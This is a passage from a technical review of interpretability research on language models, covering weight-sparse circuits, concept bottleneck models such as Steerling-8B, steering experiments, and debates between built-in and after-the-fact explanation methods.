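The rules give different answers for the third sentence, which is a same-gender prompt. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented only the second rule.

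Part of the problem may come from the rescaling that a transformer applies before its output layer. Suppose the full model's final state has length 20, with a component of 2 towards the right answer. Dividing by the length leaves 0.1. If pruning leaves a state of length 1 with a component of 0.5, dividing by the length leaves 0.5, so a few weak nodes now look decisive. When Drori held the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also did better on same-gender prompts, but in a smaller model they did worse, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

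Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun to a name would take about 100 nodes. The nonsense result therefore doesn't refute the published quote and bracket circuits, which the OpenAI team also checked by hand with activation patching. But the team acknowledged that its circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect the result, and values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable.

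Drori concludes that the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed" and leave open whether weight-sparse training is a promising direction. A sparse model has few weights, but they aren't sorted by task, so a method like pruning is still needed to find, for example, the handful used to choose between "him" and "her". Any such method is diagnostic because it is applied after training, and it has the same opportunities for error as a circuit search in GPT-2. The resulting diagram describes the pruned network, which may not work like the model it came from.

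A commenter under the post suggests a harder test. After the search has chosen its nodes, an adversary picks which of the remaining nodes to ablate so as to do the most damage. A circuit that worked only because the effects of ablating the other nodes happened to cancel out would then fail.

### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without first choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function. One rule is that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

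To score a rule f, they restore the weight only where f holds. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L_∅ its loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and L_f its loss with the weight restored where f holds. Then

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀),

score(f) = min(recovery(f), 1 − recovery(not f)).

The second part of the score penalises rules that miss places where the weight matters. For the weight with the "import" rule, restoring it on those two words removes almost all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else removes almost none, so the score is close to 1. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test requires the average score to reach 0.75 reliably over ten samples of new text.

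| Percentage of nonzero weights that pass | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models' advantage grows as the test gets stricter, which is evidence for sparse training that doesn't depend on pruned circuits. The absolute figures are less impressive. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, but under the strictest test at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models have no reliable description. The paper's conclusion that most parameters in these models are interpretable is true only because it counts the weights that are zero. Rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although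 the order of the four models tested stayed the same.

The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most use one token or its immediate neighbours. For a weight in the quote circuit, rules limited to the current token scored only −0.98, since a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Including the previous eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Descriptions of single weights can also give detail missing from a neuron's overall label. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits.

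### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, keep the weights dense but limit how many neurons can be active. Their five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and only the 8 most active at each token may contribute. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when a neuron would be active, compared with 61% in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The extra width needed seems modest. A curve fitted to 35 models suggests that making the MLPs about 2.3 times wider compensates for cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8.

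For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons preserved 95% of the predicted word's probability, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits covers a single prompt, and the search sets all other neurons to zero, so Drori's objections may apply here too. Researchers can also use the model to test diagnostic methods, because they already know its readable units. A transcoder's closest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the directions the model's neurons write, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder's.

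Both designs require a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing one and approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For an input h, the product gives

hAB = Σᵢ zᵢBᵢ, with zᵢ = h·Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is a column of A and Bᵢ a row of B. Each unit i reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

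‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Researchers can then rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the best and set the others to their averages.

The method needed a few thousand tokens of text to produce a replacement that closely matched one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, whereas the trained alternatives needed about a million. Its circuits also had fewer connections than those from a transcoder with the same prediction loss. Results were similar for one matrix in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Sparsity itself seems to explain the smaller number of connections, because exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more connections for the same effect.

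Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small is harder because the errors add up, so the researchers fine-tuned the nonzero entries afterwards. They compared the result with a similarly sparse model they had trained from scratch.

| | Text used | Loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factored GPT-2 | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factored GPT-2, fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
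| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The factored model and the model trained from scratch each have about 26.8 million nonzero weights in their layers. On two tasks, their circuits were about equally small. On two others, including the name task, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, while ablating the factored model's circuits did hurt performance.

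This method saves training tokens for anyone who already has a trained model, but the token counts exclude the text used to train GPT-2. Yan and colleagues warn that the factors aren't unique, so different settings can produce different units, and they inspected the meaning of only six units. Fine-tuning trains the factored model to predict text well, with no penalty for departing from GPT-2's computation, so its circuits may not explain how GPT-2 works, even if the two models have a similar loss.

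## Building named concepts into a language model

A weight-sparse model has few connections to trace, but someone still has to work out what its parts represent. For a concept bottleneck model, designers first list the named concepts they want to read, then train the model to make its predictions through a layer that holds one value per concept.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this design on images. One network, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and a second, f, predicts the label from the concepts alone:

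ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Their bird model estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph and then picks one of 200 species. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that value and rerun f.

How much accuracy a bottleneck model loses depends on its list of concepts. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten signs such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network. Radiologists use those signs to assign the grade, so the list probably leaves out little that matters.

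### Concepts for text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models as CB-LLM. For classification, they asked ChatGPT for concepts that suit each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. They used a sentence-embedding model to score how well each training text matched each concept, then trained a concept layer on top of an ordinary network to reproduce these scores. A linear layer turns the concepts into class scores, so each concept's contribution to a class score is its activation times a weight, as in the bag-of-words classifier. On four datasets, this model's accuracy was either above the ordinary network's or within 0.6 points of it.

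Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. The model can then rely entirely on the unnamed neurons, so that the named ones have no effect on its output. To prevent this, they used an adversary similar to the one Yu and colleagues used on leftover words. They trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make the classifier assign equal probability to every possible concept.

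To test this, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check its topic. With four news topics, the text matched the chosen topic 85% of the time with the adversary and 52% without it. With 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, it matched 76% of the time with the adversary and 21% without it. Named concepts therefore need active protection in a model with a side channel. However, these experiments used only the datasets' own labels as concepts, and *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the design for being tied to one task at a time.

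### What a concept carries besides its name

Even when a model uses a concept to make its prediction and the concept is labeled accurately, the concept can mislead readers by carrying extra information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. For example, a restaurant model might output 0.90 for "overpriced" when the reviewer liked the food and 0.99 when the reviewer didn't. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", and the concept layer would score perfectly on whether the restaurant was overpriced. But the part of the model that makes predictions from the concepts can learn to use the difference between the two values to predict the verdict on the food.

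Leakage arises when f and g train together, because g can improve the final prediction by packing extra information into the concept values. Koh and colleagues also trained f separately on the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so f could not learn to use the difference between values such as 0.90 and 0.99. On the birds, separate training raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Leakage may account for some of that difference, since joint training lets the concepts shift in whatever way helps identify the species.

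Concept labels can also leak the class label. Before training their classifier, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept, so a positive review that complains about prices counts as not "overpriced". This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also means the "overpriced" neuron learns something closer to "overpriced, and a negative review". When the team removed this concept, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model found a complaint about price in 79% of them. The rest could be that model's mistakes, or reviews in which the neuron was responding to general displeasure.

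### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and colleagues work, built concepts for general text into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The model's concepts range from broad subjects to narrow technical ones, and a few describe tone. The company automated the labeling because a trillion words were too many to label by hand.

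1. A language model read 44 million short passages from a sample of the training text and tagged each with descriptive phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, and the language model named the rest.
3. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained.
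4. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to passages and then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are noisy. An automated judge rated the network's choices on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

Since a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, the team also ran a study with people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift,

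lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

which is how much more common a word is in passages with that concept than in text generally. Nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts, and tried to name each one. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their attempts and judged 17% incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't simply approving anything plausible.

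This study did not involve Steerling. The results support the names as descriptions of groups of passages, but Steerling's internal variable for a concept could still encode something else. To check, the team had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's direction in Steerling promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### Splitting a logit into three parts

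Steerling's transformer computes a hidden state h in the usual way. Just before the output layer, two small networks read h. One gives every named concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The other does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, with activations uⱼ. Each concept also has a learned direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and these give

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û.

The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The output layer receives the sum of the three parts, so the logit of any token y is

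ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, h is (1.5, 1.2), and the output list for "disappointing" is W = (2, 1). Two named concepts and one unnamed one are active:

| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Negative review" | 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.0, 0.0) | 2.0 |
| "Cinema" | 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
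| Remainder | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Total | (1.5, 1.2) | 4.2 |

Setting "negative review" to zero lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, as long as the remainder stays at (0.2, 0.1). If the model recomputed the remainder, the new remainder would cancel the whole change and the logit would still be 4.2.

The split is exact because the remainder makes up any difference, just as error terms make an attribution graph match its model. Random directions with random activations would also give an exact split. So the equation guarantees only that the parts add up, and whether the concepts contribute much depends on training.

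Like the Backpack's sum of senses, the equation covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer computes h, and the concept module doesn't explain how.

### Making the model use its concepts

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep.

L_LM is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong words, computed after the concept module.

L_concept penalises wrong concept activations. The labels apply to whole passages and don't show which words express the concept, so the model first combines its activations across the passage:

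k_passage = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and a single token with an activation near 1 is enough to satisfy the label.

L_rec is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the named part computed from the correct labels. Minimizing this loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, which keeps the remainder small.

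L_indep penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Because the remainder can carry any information, the model may still use it as a shortcut. Training therefore applies dropout to the remainder, randomly zeroing it at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on it. The team also tried a smaller model without a remainder, but it predicted text so much worse that they kept the remainder.

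To counter leakage, they adapted the separate training that Koh and colleagues had used. At the start, the output layer always receives the correct concept labels instead of the model's own activations. The share of these substitutions then falls to half, and in a later stage to zero, because a model in use has no labels to substitute. After that, only the concept loss keeps the word-prediction loss from pushing extra information into the named activations. None of the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track directly measures leakage within a named concept.

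One of the four measures tracks overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and lower is better. It fell from 1.91 after the main training run to 1.55 after the next stage, then rose to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that answers may involve quite different concepts from the questions before them, which would make the concepts harder to predict.

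### A familiar way to remove a word

Steerling also differs from most language models in how it writes. It is a diffusion language model, trained to restore randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the position where it is most confident, before moving to the next block.

Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly to fix a weakness of input attribution, which often depends on how a model handles missing words, even though ordinary training doesn't prepare it for them. Steerling is trained on masked text, so it has learned what to predict when a word is unknown. Earlier work by Madsen and others used masking during fine-tuning, and Hase and colleagues had also trained classifiers on masked copies of their texts. Steerling extends masking to the whole of training. When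 the team later taught the model to follow instructions, they kept masking words in the user's prompt as well as in the answer, so that the model could still handle masked prompts.

Steerling computes its word scores using integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word, although the paper describes the path as one the model was trained on. In training, a position holds either a word or a mask, never a blend such as 30% "not" and 70% mask, but integrated gradients averages over such blends. Masking a word and recording the change in the logit would avoid this problem. The four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so they provide no evidence on how faithful the word scores are.

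Steerling can also search for training passages similar to its output, but the researchers don't claim that the retrieved passages caused that output. If Steerling writes a false date, the search may return several passages about the same event, but removing them from the training data might not have changed the answer. Another model's encoder produced the stored passage vectors, and a small network maps Steerling's hidden states into that encoder's space for the search.

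### How much of a prediction has a name

The share of a prediction that passes through concepts is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

For Steerling's base model, before instruction training, the average was 0.876. The remainder therefore accounts for about an eighth of the logit's total magnitude, which is a good result because it could have accounted for all of it.

But this share includes unnamed concepts. In the worked example, it is 3.7/4.2, or 0.88, while the two named concepts account for only 2.8/4.2, or 0.67. The 0.876 is therefore an upper limit on the share that Steerling's named concepts contribute, and their actual share could be far lower. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and for each token it may use up to 128 unnamed concepts, compared with 32 named ones.

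A person can try to label an unnamed concept afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder's features, with the same risk of error. Unlike those features, the unnamed concepts are directions that Steerling itself uses to produce its output.

### Steering through a concept

If a concept's direction means what its name says, adding the direction should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues steer by changing the hidden state at each masked position t, in every layer from a chosen one upwards:

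hₜ ← hₜ + γ K_c / ‖K_c‖,

where γ sets the strength. The change enters the transformer below the concept module, so its effect passes through layers that the exact sum doesn't describe.

The evaluation used 72 random concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

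| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After main training: no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training: concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training: steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training: steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but damaged the text. About a third of the concepts never activated in the concept module at any steering strength. The team attributed this to the fact that concept directions had not been injected during training, so it added four short training phases in which the model received a concept's direction at the words that expressed it. The loss fell when the concept activated and related words became more likely.

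Training the model to respond to injected directions improved the scores but made them weaker evidence about interpretability, because a model trained this way will respond whether or not a direction had much influence on its ordinary predictions. Even with this training, steering only about matched what a plain prompt had achieved on the earlier version.

Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it lowers the logits of related words but raises those of words that point the opposite way. For example, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". To prevent this, the team now subtracts only from the logits of words that the concept would have promoted.

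### A test on medical triage

Steerling's concepts did poorly in their main outside test. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the base model 400 short patient cases and asked whether each needed urgent action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and Steerling identified 51 of those. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes by overriding the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The table shows results for the 132 hazardous cases that a doctor had written for the study. In both rows, the team set the chosen concepts to zero, the most successful fixed setting they tried for the hazard concepts.

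| | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Choosing the relevant concepts did no better than choosing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concept layer contributes very little to the output, and they point out that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 33,732 concepts it leaves about 27 per case above the threshold, and a short medical note shouldn't involve many more than that. A more worrying result is that the hazard concepts had nearly the same average activation in the cases Steerling caught (0.053) as in those it missed (0.051).

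The experiment also has problems, and much of its apparent effect may be chance. Steerling seems to have sampled its answers randomly, since the researchers mention switching sampling off only for some of their tests on another model. Steerling originally caught 36% of these hazards. If it had answered every case again at random with the same success rate, it would have corrected about 36% of its misses and lost about 64% of its catches. The figures for random concepts are close to that, at 31% and 62%. The researchers also replaced activation values, whereas Guide Labs adds directions to the hidden states. They describe the whole library as medical, though only 8% of its concepts are.

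Still, a user who reads "drug interaction" in a list of concepts would expect changing it to have a specific effect, and this test found no sign of one. The same study had more success with an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. At the strongest setting tried, adding a direction that separated the model's correct answers from its misses corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 catches.

### The cost in performance

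Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module worsens a model's performance by training many small models with and without it, using compute budgets that spanned three orders of magnitude. They included both diffusion models like Steerling and ordinary models that generate text from left to right. In both groups, the models with the concept module improved slightly faster as compute grew.

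This doesn't mean that concepts help large models. The library is the same size for every model, so the concept module made up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest ones, which have 10 million parameters in the transformer, but only 4% in Steerling. This put the small models with concepts at an unusual disadvantage, which shrinks as models get larger. The researchers conclude only that the performance lost by adding concepts doesn't grow with scale.

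All four interpretability metrics also improved with compute. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 0.876 of Steerling's predictions, slightly worse than the 0.915 that curves fitted to the small models had predicted. Its concept directions scored 3.77 for matching their names, also slightly worse than the predicted 3.87. The overlap between named and unnamed parts was lower than predicted in the base model, but instruction training then raised it.

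For full-sized comparisons, the paper uses other developers' open models, which took 2 to 16 times more compute to train. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on a different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
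| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model comes within about 10% of its peers' average, but the instruction-trained model, which most people would want to use, is about 26% below its peers' average.

It is hard to tell how much of either gap is due to the concepts. Steerling had less compute, and its main training run contained little mathematics and code. The second half of that run also masked too much of the text, which lowered the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU by about a quarter from its peak until later training reversed the drop. Comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module would separate the effect of the concepts from these other causes, but the paper makes such comparisons only at smaller sizes.

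The peers in the table are small models from 2025 or earlier, far behind the best models of late 2026. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the same concept library would take up less than 1% of a frontier-sized model's parameters. A model that size would presumably need many more concepts to describe what it has learned, and the researchers hope to expand the library to millions of them.

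## The arguments for diagnosing models and for building them interpretable

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against diagnostic methods. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong" because if an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation worth having therefore differs from the model on some inputs, and its users don't know which ones. For example, a simple imitation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten.

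An imitation that always agrees with the original model may still work differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the linear model could use race even if COMPAS never does.

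This argument works best against explanations that imitate the model. A narrower diagnostic result can be incomplete without being wrong. If deleting "good" from "not good" raises a model's score from −1.5 to −0.5, that result is true of the model on that phrase, and becomes false only if someone applies it to other sentences. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to refute methods one counterexample at a time, since every simplification has counterexamples. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

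### From tables to text

Rudin also argues that people rarely need the opaque model, because an equally accurate readable one often exists. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found a list of three rules with similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
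- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

Rudin offers a conjecture about why accurate interpretable models exist. A finite dataset isn't enough to identify one best model, because many different models perform nearly equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features.

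Raw text differs from tabular data because the meaning of a word depends on its context. "Good" can count for or against a film depending on the words around it, while "number of prior offences" means the same thing in every row of a table. People can sometimes turn text into meaningful columns. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from data that included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with features the team had refined over many rounds. That approach suits a narrow question, but any model that can continue all kinds of text well has to store a great deal about the world. The set of accurate language models may include some with a clearer internal structure, but none as simple as a list of three rules.

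For images, where deep networks have a large advantage, Rudin recommends adding a readable layer at the end of the network. The layer compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, such as a sparrow's throat, and adds up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones without the added layer, but ordinary layers still compute the features it compares. The Backpack and Steerling-8B have the same limitation, since their readable sums depend on an ordinary transformer.

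### What a readable model lets people do

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that researchers call models interpretable without saying in what sense. He separates three:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution.

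The three-rule list is simulatable, but a bag-of-words classifier with 50,000 words isn't, even though each of its weights has a meaning. Lipton concludes that huge linear models, long rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep networks, and those inputs make the linear models less decomposable.

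By these standards, none of the self-interpretable language models is simulatable, because nobody can work through 33,732 concepts or millions of sparse weights. The models have readable parts, but researchers have to test whether those parts answer a given question. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" on trust. They give the example of attention, which many researchers treated as inherently interpretable until others tested it. Select-then-predict models are a similar case, because researchers often overstate their guarantee.

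Lipton also criticizes careless diagnosis. An explanation tuned to satisfy people can hide the real reason for a decision, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" to disguise discrimination.

### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs blame ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions. Diagnostic methods assume that the finished model has a meaningful structure anyway and try to recover it. The researchers' alternative is to state what a valid explanation requires and train for it. Their five conditions differ in how much the design can settle in advance:

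| Condition | In plain words | Settled by the design | Left to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nativeness | The model computes its output through the variables named in the explanation | Yes: the concepts lie on the path to the output | – |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how far an edit will move the logit | For edits to the final sum of concepts | Edits in earlier layers, and removal of several words together |
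| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edit | For masked words, which are common in training | Whether edited concepts keep to values seen in training |
| Interpretation | The label describes what the variable encodes | No: labelled examples only encourage it | Whether people recognise the concept, and whether it carries anything else |
| Coverage | The readable parts account for enough of the prediction | No: extra training losses only encourage it | The actual share |

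Agreement has a precise form. If Δ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ the change that the explanation implies, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for a chosen tolerance ξ. An explanation that predicts a fall of 2.0 passes at a tolerance of 0.2 if the logit falls by 1.9. Someone must be able to calculate Δ̂ without running the edited model.

Word scores have trouble meeting that requirement. The score for deleting a word comes from running the model without that word, so it can't count as a prediction of that run. Adding two words' scores could still predict the effect of deleting both, but this fails for "not good", where the scores add up to −4.5 and the words together contribute only −1.5. Training on masked text prepares the model for inputs with missing words, but it doesn't make the effects of the deletions add up.

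Madsen and colleagues use the conditions to classify the failures of diagnosis. Probes, sparse autoencoders, gradients and written reasoning fail the agreement condition, and methods that remove words fail the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues concede that each method can succeed in principle, but their claim that ordinary training never creates the necessary structure is too strong. Two models had such structure without being trained to have it. A 2018 language model represented the number of a verb along one direction, and moving its hidden state along a direction found by a probe corrected some of its verbs. Claude 3.5 Haiku held "Texas" in a replaceable form, and swapping it for "California" produced "Sacramento". But researchers can't be sure before the test that the structure will be there. Gao and colleagues add that experiments of this kind explain small pieces faithfully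 but are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose "dull" and "tedious" always occur together in a set of training reviews. One linear classifier gives "dull" a weight of −2 and "tedious" a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. They score every training review identically, and each classifier's weights fully explain its scores. But a writer who wants to avoid a negative label should delete "dull" under the first classifier and "tedious" under the second. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem, in which a single network had many acceptable explanations.

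According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The example also contradicts this assumption. Anyone who accepts it will call a method unfaithful for explaining the two classifiers differently, even though the different explanations are correct.

Rudin welcomes multiplicity because it lets experts choose the model they find easiest to read. Madsen and colleagues consider it a danger because any advice or edit based on an explanation depends on which model happened to come out of training. To address this, their training recipe gives every model the same concept library, the same mask to represent a missing word and the same way of splitting the logit, so people can compare the explanations from two training runs line by line.

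Two training runs can produce different numbers even when the terms are fixed. One run might attribute 2.0 of a logit to "negative review" and 0.8 to "cinema", and another run the reverse. Each run also learns its own unnamed concepts and underlying transformer. Fixing the terms is still useful because it makes the disagreement visible. How much this disagreement matters depends on the question. An auditor of one deployed model needs only that model's reasons. A scientist who hopes to learn about the world from a model has a harder problem, because the model's reasons may come from an accident of training.

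### A direct comparison on BERT

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, compared built-in word scores with diagnostic ones on the same tasks. Their design starts from the fact that, for any single input, many networks approximately compute

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x),

a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. The bias b(x) belongs to no word, so they remove every bias from the network. They also replace each ordinary product w·x with

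B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. Setting B to 1 leaves an ordinary product with ŵ. At 1.5, the value they chose, a unit responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For inputs of length 1, cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 normally give responses of 0.9 and 0.1. With B-cos they give 0.85 and 0.03, so the ratio rises from 9 to 27. This pressure should make the weights line up with patterns that matter for the task.

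In a B-cos model, each word's score is the product of its embedding and its weights, and the scores add up to the logit. But the weights, W(x), depend on the whole text, so deleting one word changes the weights of the others. Ji and colleagues warn that a built-in sum like this doesn't guarantee meaningful scores, since the weights can absorb interactions and accidental correlations. B-cos scores therefore need the same tests as any other scores.

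Wang, Rao and colleagues converted BERT, fine-tuned it on three tasks and measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in confidence as the top-ranked words are removed. For comparison, they ran six diagnostic methods on an ordinary BERT and five of them on the converted one.

| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | News topics | Movie reviews | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT, best diagnostic method | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
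| B-cos BERT, best diagnostic method | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, built-in scores | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The paper reports that B-cos BERT's built-in scores lead the best diagnostic method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. But these are two different models, and one model's confidence may fall faster when words are removed. LIME, for instance, scored 13 to 19 points higher on B-cos BERT than on ordinary BERT. Within B-cos BERT, the built-in scores lead by about 9 points, which is the fairer estimate of what they add.

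A second test, which doesn't remove words, joins passages with different labels and measures how much of the positive score for each label falls on its own passage. The built-in scores reached 87.9% on news and 77.6% on hate speech, compared with 84.5% and 67.2% for the best diagnostic method on ordinary BERT. On movie reviews, sampled Shapley values did slightly better, at 71.3% compared with 70.3% for the built-in scores.

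Five students also rated explanations of 50 texts. They found the built-in ones easier to understand and agreed with them more, which is evidence only that these explanations are plausible.

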